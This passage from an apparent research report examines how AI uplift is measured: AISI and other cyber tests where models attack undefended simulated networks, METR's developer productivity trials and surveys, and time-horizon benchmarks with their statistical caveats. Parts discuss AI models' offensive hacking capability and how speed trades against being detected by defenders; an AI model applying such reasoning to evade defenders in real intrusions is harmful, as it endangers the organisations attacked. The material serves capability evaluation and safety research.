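According to the same report, the median solution in this competition came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. That is a 1.9-fold speed-up in two years, but the challenges, the competitors and their preparation also changed. The agents' accounts supplied only 4.2% of the correct answers in 2026, so they can't directly explain much of the change. People may also have used AI through their own accounts, which this figure wouldn't count.

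As in the Active Site trial, these times also depend on the order in which people worked on the tasks. Teams whose agents attempt many challenges at once can record earlier solve times even if each challenge takes just as much work.

### Tests in which nobody fights back

In most of these exercises, the target does nothing to stop the attacker. Sperisen and colleagues warn that capture-the-flag exercises may be nearing saturation, the point at which models score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish them. They expect simulated networks without defenders to reach that point soon too, and call for tests in which people or systems detect and counter attacks.

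AISI had reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network so far, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two Astra models therefore get the same pass/fail score, but GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz (2026), in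 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Its quickest run took about five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Zero Energy ran automated protection software but still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the factor of 2.8 compares two models and doesn't measure uplift.

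When defenders are present, working faster can raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, and the attack ends when they do. An attack that takes 42.6 hours then has about an 11% chance of succeeding, and one that takes 15.4 hours has about a 45% chance.

However, working faster may make an attacker easier to notice. If it raised the hourly chance of detection from 5% to about 13%, the faster attack would be no more likely to succeed than the slower one. Real attackers sometimes have to work slowly, or wait between steps, to avoid attention. Participants in an undefended exercise have no reason to do this, so they may finish much sooner than someone carefully attacking a defended network.

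Undefended exercises also don't test how well a model reacts when a defender interferes. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the two Astra models solved Zero Energy. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did worse on tasks that required quick decisions and showed clear weaknesses in operational security, which includes avoiding detection. Newer models may have improved, but their speed on an undefended network is poor evidence of that.

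Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of attack alone leave out the counterbalancing uplift that AI gives defenders. In the example above, AI that raised defenders' hourly chance of detection from 5% to 13% would cancel the faster model's advantage.

Tests with active defenders are more complex and expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. To compare models fairly, evaluators would have to keep the defence the same across tests. They could also let each attack run to its end and record when the defenders first noticed it and when it reached its goal. From these times, they could work out whether the attack would have succeeded against a team that needs ten minutes to respond, or one that needs a day.

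## Trials and surveys of programmers and AI researchers

In the biology and hacking trials, so few people finished the harder tasks that there were hardly any completion times to compare. Experienced programmers usually finish their work with or without AI, so researchers time them, because a pass/fail score would be almost useless. The most direct measurements of time saved therefore come from programming.

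Programming is also a proxy for AI research, one of the three domains in which developers test for dangerous capabilities. If AI makes AI researchers faster, more capable models arrive sooner and everyone else has less time to prepare, even if nobody has gained a new ability. The proxy is imperfect because researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company, whereas METR's trials time individual programmers.

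### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from large open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, dividing big jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task and measured how long the work took.

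Developers in this trial took 19% longer with AI, a speed-up factor of 0.84, but they believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%. Their estimate was off by roughly 40 percentage points.

Because METR randomised tasks rather than people, each developer worked under both conditions and differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out, which matters a great deal with only 16 participants. The tasks were real work on code the developers knew well. The result is therefore good evidence about developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but weak evidence about novices, unfamiliar code or later models.

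### The later trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, mainly to explain why they didn't trust them. The data cover more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom were in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up factor |
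|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 people | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. But if the results in the first two rows were independent, a change as large as the one between them would occur by chance only about one time in forty. The ten people who returned may have differed from the six who didn't, so newer tools aren't the only possible explanation for the change.

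METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It bases this on conversations with participants, and considers the trial data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

### Who refused, and what they held back

Participants had to do about half of the tasks they submitted without AI. A growing share of developers were unwilling to do that, and those who expected the most from AI would give up the most by taking part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer from the first trial was torn about returning because they wanted to help but also liked using AI.

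Developers who did take part could still keep using AI where they most wanted it by not submitting those tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had held some back. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and two are like the ones in that complaint.

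| Tasks in the trial | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 56 hours | 20 hours | 2.8 |
| Only the eight she submits | 16 hours | 16 hours | 1 |

The participant removed the entire effect by holding back a fifth of her tasks. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after she has chosen which tasks to submit.

Even if she submitted everything, the published figure might not be 2.8. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reconstructs METR's method as a regression on the logarithm of completion time. That kind of analysis averages proportional changes, so a 20-hour task counts no more than a two-hour one. Eight tasks with a factor of 1 and two with a factor of 10 then average about 1.6. This average reasonably describes a typical task, but predicting how soon the whole list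 will be finished requires the ratio of total hours.

Some developers also submitted tasks but did not complete the ones METR assigned to be done without AI. One developer completed none of them. If three such tasks would have taken two, four and twelve hours, and the developer abandons the longest, the average recorded time falls from six hours to three, and unaided work looks twice as fast as it is. The trial then has the same bias as one that times only the people who finish, even though everyone in it was capable of finishing.

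### Whether the missing tasks would have shown a large speed-up

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This conclusion assumes that developers know where AI helps them. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because its developers expected AI to save them time but took longer with it.

TFD's reanalysis of METR's published data estimates a speed-up of 6% across all the developers. The estimate was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, though much less than the developers supposed. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation and doesn't give confidence intervals, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

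TFD also roughly estimates what the missing data would add. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that they resemble the ones in the trial that gained most. These assumptions, which deliberately lean towards a high figure, give an overall speed-up of about 20%. The true figure could still be higher. If some of the tasks people withheld really would have gone from 20 hours to two, they would have gained far more than anything in TFD's estimates, where the largest speed-up for any developer is 25%.

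Other problems bias the estimates in less predictable directions. Some developers told METR that they now attempt different kinds of work that suit agents better. Time saved on those tasks can overstate the gain in value, as with the engineer who switched from documents to code changes.

### Several agents at once

The developers in the first trial could say when they were working on a task. By the second trial, many were using agents that work for long stretches without them, and some ran several at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that this complicates any measure based on time per task.

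A hypothetical developer has three tasks that would each take her two hours by hand, one after another. She gives each to a separate agent at nine o'clock, and all three are finished at half past eleven. She spends half an hour of that time on each task, writing instructions and checking code, and uses the remaining hour to answer email.

| What she records | By hand | With agents | Speed-up factor |
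|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time for one task | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 0.8 |
| Elapsed time for all three | 6 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.4 |
| Active time for one task | 2 hours | 0.5 hours | 4 |

Participants in a trial that asks how long each task took could interpret the question differently. One might give an answer that makes AI look like a hindrance, even though she finished a day's work in a morning.

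Concurrent work can also distort the comparison between conditions. If a developer does a task by hand while an agent works on something else, the agent's questions interrupt her, and the task takes longer than it would have without AI. That delay would inflate the measured time savings from AI. METR judged its timing problems to be less severe than its problems with the selection of people and tasks, but the timing problems affect the heaviest users most.

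One of several other designs METR has considered is to assign each person to do all their work either with or without AI, which gives them less reason to be selective about tasks. But recruitment would probably get harder, because people who dislike doing half their work without AI would dislike doing all of it that way even more. The trial would also be less precise, because differences in skill between developers would no longer cancel out, and 57 people provide far fewer independent comparisons than 800 tasks.

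Another approach is to use records of ordinary work instead of running a trial. METR used 5,305 transcripts from a coding agent for the analysis of its own staff that counted ten-minute windows of activity. This didn't require anyone to work without AI, but it did require a guess at how long the work would otherwise have taken.

### Two models on one fixed task

If researchers set the task in advance, participants can't hold back the work that AI does best. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to do the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data).

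People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight. The speed-up factor is therefore 8 ÷ 4.4, or about 1.8.

This method times progress towards a result, so nobody has to finish the task. That suits research, where a task may have no definite end. A script, for example, can always be made a little faster. Some invented results show how it works.

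| Active hours spent | Script's running time, older model | Script's running time, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 4.4 | 49 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 6 | 46 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 8 | 45 minutes | 43 minutes |

The final scores differ by only two minutes, but the group with the newer model reaches a score of 45 minutes 1.8 times as fast. The result of a pass/fail test depends on the target as well as the deadline. Within eight hours, both groups reach 45 minutes, but only the group with the newer model reaches 44.

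The factor also depends on the target. For a target of 46 minutes, it is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. When progress has nearly stopped, as it has for the older model in the last two hours, a tiny difference in the result corresponds to a large difference in time. Publishing the whole curve for each model would show whether a factor like 1.8 holds throughout or only near the end.

Counting only active time keeps hours spent waiting for agents from being treated as work, but it doesn't measure how long the whole task takes. Suppose the newer model works alone for longer between messages, so a task takes 4.4 active hours and 12 hours of waiting, compared with 8 active hours and 4 of waiting for the older model. The newer model cuts the person's own work by almost half, but the result arrives after 16.4 hours instead of 12. A researcher with other things to do would prefer the newer model unless they had a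 deadline that evening.

### What is missing without an unaided group

Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the factor of 1.8 measures the speedup from Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6. The total uplift from Fable 5 on this task is 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6, which the pilot didn't measure. The total would be 1.8 if Opus 4.6 didn't change people's speed, and 3.6 if it made them twice as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed METR's first developers, the total would be 1.5.

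The relative figure is enough for some decisions. A developer that has already decided how heavily to guard one model mainly needs to know how much the next one differs. The design also avoids the worst recruitment problem, because every participant gets a capable model, though some might still resent getting the older one.

METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results, which would let it keep measuring uplift even after no volunteers were willing to work without AI. Errors would multiply too, so if each of five comparisons overstated the improvement by 10%, the combined factor would be 61% too high. Occasionally including a group without AI, even a small and well-paid one, would help limit the accumulated error.

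The larger limitation is that this is only one task, and people and models get quick feedback on every idea because anybody can run the script and see whether it has got faster. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and may not find out for months whether they chose well. A factor of 1.8 at making a script run faster could go with a much smaller gain at choosing questions.

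### What people believe AI saves them

Asking people how much time AI saves is far easier than timing them. But developers in METR's first trial, who had just done the work, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A much larger experiment suggests that this kind of error isn't limited to programmers.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,237 American adults for *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. They asked 401 people to predict how long the tasks would take. The other 836 did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a hidden timer recorded how long each task took.

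People predicted their unaided times accurately, with an average error of under three seconds. They expected AI to save more than a minute per task, but the people who used it took almost a minute longer than predicted. Overall, times with and without AI did not differ significantly, though AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones.

The forecasters were furthest off on a logic problem. They expected AI to save people over two minutes, but it slowed them down by nearly two minutes, partly because the chatbot gave long answers that were hard to follow. The chatbot took an average of 2.9 seconds to reply, so waiting for it was rarely the main delay. People spent the rest of the time writing their requests and dealing with the answers.

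People found the work easier with AI, rating the effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saved effort for saved time. Saved effort could still matter for safety, because some attackers stop when they lose patience. AI that made the work less tiring could keep them going even if no step took less time.

The experiment is weak evidence of how much time current models save on long projects. Its tasks took minutes, GPT-4o is an old model, and Yu and colleagues analyzed only acceptable answers, though this excluded just 6.3% of the responses without AI and 4.0% of those with it. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the experiment also can't show whether someone would have corrected the mistake after doing the tasks, though the developers in METR's study did not.

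### The survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. Their median answers were that AI let them work at three times the speed and produce 1.4 to 2 times the value.

METR asked about value in several ways to see whether the answers agreed. For example, it asked people how long they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in the same month without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should answer "half" to the second question, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR removed only 3% of respondents for giving very inconsistent answers, so most people were probably trying but found the questions hard.

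The answers about the past are also suspect. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR was timing developers and finding a slowdown. The results could both be right, since METR studied different people and measured speed rather than value. But after the first trial, one would expect people to remember a benefit that timing their work would not have shown.

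METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. It had doubts about two others and too little information on another two. The seventh seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. METR's employees, who know the results of the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

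Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and half of all respondents regularly used the coding agent Claude Code. The survey may therefore also have attracted the AI enthusiasts whom the second trial lost because they wouldn't work without AI for $50 an hour. If so, this difference in who took part made the trial's figures too low and the survey's too high.

Correcting the survey using the error from the first trial gives a speed-up factor of about 1.4 or 2, depending on the method. A threefold speed-up means that work takes 33% of the time it used to. Adding the developers' error of 40 percentage points gives 73%, a factor of about 1.4. Alternatively, the developers believed the factor was 1.25 when it was 0.84, an overestimate of about half, and reducing 3 in the same proportion gives 2. Nothing in the data favours either method, or shows that people in 2026 were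 making the same mistake as 16 developers a year earlier.

AI companies use such surveys to assess how much their models speed up their own research. According to METR, Anthropic's safety reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the one for Claude Mythos on a poll of 130. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than the people doing the work. Managers would still be estimating, not measuring time. As far as METR knows, its first trial is still the only study that both timed people and asked them how much time AI had saved them.

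## Benchmarks graded by how long people take

METR has trouble finding programmers who will work without AI, but it can time people on a set of tasks once and then give every new model the same tasks. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, its best-known measure. The horizon measures only how hard a task the model can do, but readers easily mistake it for time saved because it is stated in minutes or hours.

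### Calculating a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take about 30 hours. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long the successful attempts took.
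2. A model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of passing from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of passing, t is the human completion time, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the same formula simplifies to:

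p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50% for any β. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths.

| Human completion time | Attempts passed | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 of 20 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 of 20 | 20% |

The best fit has a 50% horizon of about four hours and a β of about 1. Evaluators can use the same curve to find horizons at other success rates, and this model's 80% horizon is one hour. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

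The formula doesn't include how long the model took. A second model that passed the same attempts but spent ten hours on each four-hour task would have the same four-hour horizon, even though a person would have finished sooner. Each attempt is still scored pass/fail, and partial progress on a hard task usually counts as zero.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can combine tasks the model always passes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR.

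### One task, several lengths

A time horizon is only as reliable as the human completion times it is based on. Suppose six people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three finish, in two, four and eight hours, and the other three run out of time. Evaluators could record very different lengths for this task.

| Method | Recorded length |
|---|---|
| Fastest person | 2 hours |
| Geometric mean of the three who finished | 4 hours |
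| Geometric mean of all six, with the others counted at the limit | 5.7 hours |
| Expert's guess, within a factor of four of 4 hours | 1 to 16 hours |
| Someone who already knows the software and is ten times as fast | 24 minutes |

The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product, which makes it less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average. The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h, so halving every recorded task time in a benchmark would halve every model's horizon without any change in what the models could do.

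METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. On the longer tasks in the original paper, only 286 of 454 human attempts succeeded, so this method makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and models look less capable. Timing only the finishers in a trial creates much the same bias. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because their payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to another task. Some people also failed because they were bored or lacked the right expertise, and those failures are weak evidence of how hard the task would be for a model. The time horizon calculated for the people themselves was about an hour and a half, even though they were paid for up to eight hours per task.

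*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Cut-offs matter most for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks within METR's benchmark. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates each task at eight hours and sets the pass mark near the average human score. In an analysis of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, whose lengths were set by the cut-off, though METR thinks the high scores on them were legitimate.

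Many long tasks have no recorded human times. METR (2026) enlarged its benchmark to 228 tasks in January. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five, and researchers estimated the length of the rest. METR calculated, from tasks with both an estimate and a recorded time, that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A single person's recorded time isn't much more accurate, at a factor of about three.

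Errors like these inflate the time horizons of the best models, because the tasks rated longest are more likely to have been overestimated. METR's rough correction lowers those models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. If both corrections are right, this one would roughly cancel the increase from counting failed human attempts.

Records of hacking contests often give only the time of the first team to solve a challenge, and that team may be several experts working together. If a typical expert needs six hours and the fastest team needs 90 minutes, using the team's time makes the horizon a quarter of what it should be. The recorded time can also be too long, because a team may have spent its first hours on other challenges.

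Peters (2025) relied partly on contest times in an early estimate of models' time horizons for hacking. The best models of June 2025 had a horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on software. Fast contest times may explain some of that gap, but most of the other human times were estimates, and each model had only one attempt per task.

### Outsiders and insiders

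The largest discrepancy in task times comes from who is being timed. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took to solve a few real problems from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors were skilled, but had to learn how the project worked and what some of its tools were for.

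The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A model with a two-hour horizon on the contractors' scale would therefore have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes on the maintainers'. This range is very approximate because the comparison rests on four problems, and the two scales don't differ by a constant factor. The maintainers' simplest job was writing comments in ten files, which took them less than five minutes, but the models failed at it in all of their attempts, about 30 in total.

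For a safety test, outsiders are often the more relevant comparison, because someone breaking into a company's network doesn't usually know it as well as the staff who run it. But a disgruntled employee does know the network, and an AI researcher knows their own company's code. To measure how much work AI saves these people, evaluators would need to time insiders on the tasks.

### Levels and trends

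If the human times are all wrong by the same factor, the horizons change but their growth rate doesn't. For example, if every task really takes people twice as long as recorded, a rise from one hour to two becomes a rise from two hours to four, which is still one doubling. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

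The exception is an error that varies with task length. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, long tasks would look too short and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2023, METR measured a doubling time of 165 days with the original tasks and 131 days with the enlarged set. Switching to the enlarged set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed. Estimates for individual models are even less certain. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses an estimate of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a confidence interval from under two hours to 21 hours.

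The shape of the curve can make a better performance look worse. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. On a logistic curve, a capable model almost never fails a very easy task, so a few such failures make the whole fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

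### Horizons for hacking

In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to attacks on computer systems. Ten security professionals helped establish how long the tasks take people. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months measured from 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours. Each attempt was capped at two million tokens (fragments of words), counting both what the model read and what it wrote.

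The cap greatly affects the result. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens. If horizons double every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Some of it may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, because rerunning only the failures gives the model another chance at tasks it failed by bad luck without retesting those it passed by good luck. Rerunning every task with the larger budget would separate the two effects.

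*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a separate series from the UK's AISI. AISI defines a model's horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds in 80% of attempts, so its horizons are shorter than Lyptus's for the same ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

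AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 passed five of the six on every attempt, and Mythos Preview passed all six. When AISI removed the cap, success rates were so high that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time, which an attacker would not need to do. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

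These horizons could help estimate how much expert labour an attacker no longer needs to hire. If a model can do a three-hour job alone, an attacker who would have paid a specialist to do it might now pay only for computing. But a horizon doesn't show whether an untrained person would recognise a successful result or know which job to give the model next.

### Running out of long tasks

To locate a horizon, evaluators need tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. If it passes everything, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 hours can fit the results almost equally well. METR had largely reached that point by May 2026, when it added Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

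Its November update uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's main figures: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

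Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive. Suppose METR wants three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks, half of all attempts succeed, and every attempt takes 40 hours. It would need 7,200 hours of skilled work, nearly three times the total in the original paper. Estimating the lengths instead is quicker, but it brings back the errors of expert guesses on the longest tasks, where those errors matter most.

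Longer tasks are also harder to grade. METR's original tasks all have automatic scoring, which works for speeding up a program or fixing a bug, but long projects often need a person to judge whether the result is good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations for the November update, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

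A single horizon of one working week would hide this difference. If choosing what to investigate takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI doesn't speed it up, the overall speed-up can't exceed a factor of about 3.3, even if a model can do very long tasks.

### From a horizon to time saved

To turn a horizon into a speed-up factor, take the simplest case, in which a person gives the task to a model once and does it herself if the model fails:

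active time with AI = prompting + checking + (1 − p) × time to do it by hand

Elapsed time also includes waiting for the model. Suppose a programmer would take four hours to do a task by hand. With the model, she spends 15 minutes writing instructions and 45 minutes checking the result. The chance p comes from the model's horizon, with β equal to 1.

| Model's 50% horizon | Chance of passing | Her active time | Speed-up factor |
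|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 180 minutes | 1.3 |
| 16 hours | 80% | 108 minutes | 2.2 |
| 64 hours | 94% | 74 minutes | 3.2 |
| No failures at all | 100% | 60 minutes | 4 |

The horizon grows sixteenfold between the first row and the third, but the speed-up factor rises only from 1.3 to 3.2. Prompting and checking then become the bottleneck, so extending the horizon further saves very little time on this task. A longer horizon might still let her hand over longer tasks that she previously had to do herself.

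How easily she can repair a failed attempt can matter as much as the model's time horizon. If a failed attempt leaves most of the work done and she can fix it in an hour, her active time with the four-hour model falls to 90 minutes and the factor doubles to 2.7. A pass/fail benchmark doesn't measure this, because it counts an almost finished program as a failure, just like a useless one. It also doesn't measure which failures she would miss. Those shorten her recorded time, but someone has to deal with them later.

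There is little data on how long checking takes, but Kwa and colleagues recorded how long people took to score the models' solutions to problems from METR's own project. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average and contractors eight. One of the repairs took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. If checking took each of them the average time for their group, AI could make the maintainer at most 1.4 times as fast, even if it never failed and needed no instructions. Under the same assumptions, the same model, with the same horizon, could make the contractor about ten times as fast.

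Outsiders may therefore save far more time than insiders, if they can tell a correct solution from a wrong one. It is doubtful that they can, because the contractors' scores were much less consistent with each other than the maintainers'.

Another option is to measure the person and the model together, as METR did in its pilot with two Claude models. The pilot compared active human time, including time spent on prompting, checking and repair. RE-Bench includes a very similar task, but there a model's attempt counts only as a pass or a fail on an eight-hour task.

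### What critics object to

The horizon chart is much better known than its caveats. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. It says an eight-hour horizon refers to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in eight hours, on a limited range of technical tasks with clear instructions. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

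Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR's chart and real work is enormous. For tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time, he finds that the task lengths estimated from the chart are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. He inferred each model's horizon from a separate index of benchmark scores rather than using METR's direct measurements, which adds uncertainty.

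METR's own findings would predict some of the gap. If the companies measure a task's length by how long their experienced staff would take, the difference between insiders and outsiders could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Real tasks are also messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 features, such as unclear goals, changing circumstances and limited resources, each of their longer tasks had. The average was 3.2 and none had more than 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered models' success rates by about eight percentage points.

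Their main defence was that models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. That supports using the trend in horizons, but not applying their level to ordinary work. Naam disputes the trend too. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. His evidence covers only a few months at one company, so it can't settle the matter, but it is closer to the work people want to forecast.

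Statisticians have raised a different objection, that equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could grow quickly over the easier range without a comparable improvement in ability.

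Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. On this view, a claim that AI is improving exponentially is partly a claim about the chosen scale. METR has responded to questions about the shape of the trend by saying that an exponential fits its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A good fit shows that the trend is regular in human hours, but it doesn't show that each doubling adds the same amount of ability. Human hours are still useful for estimating how much skilled labour a model could replace, as long as the tasks measured resemble the work in question.

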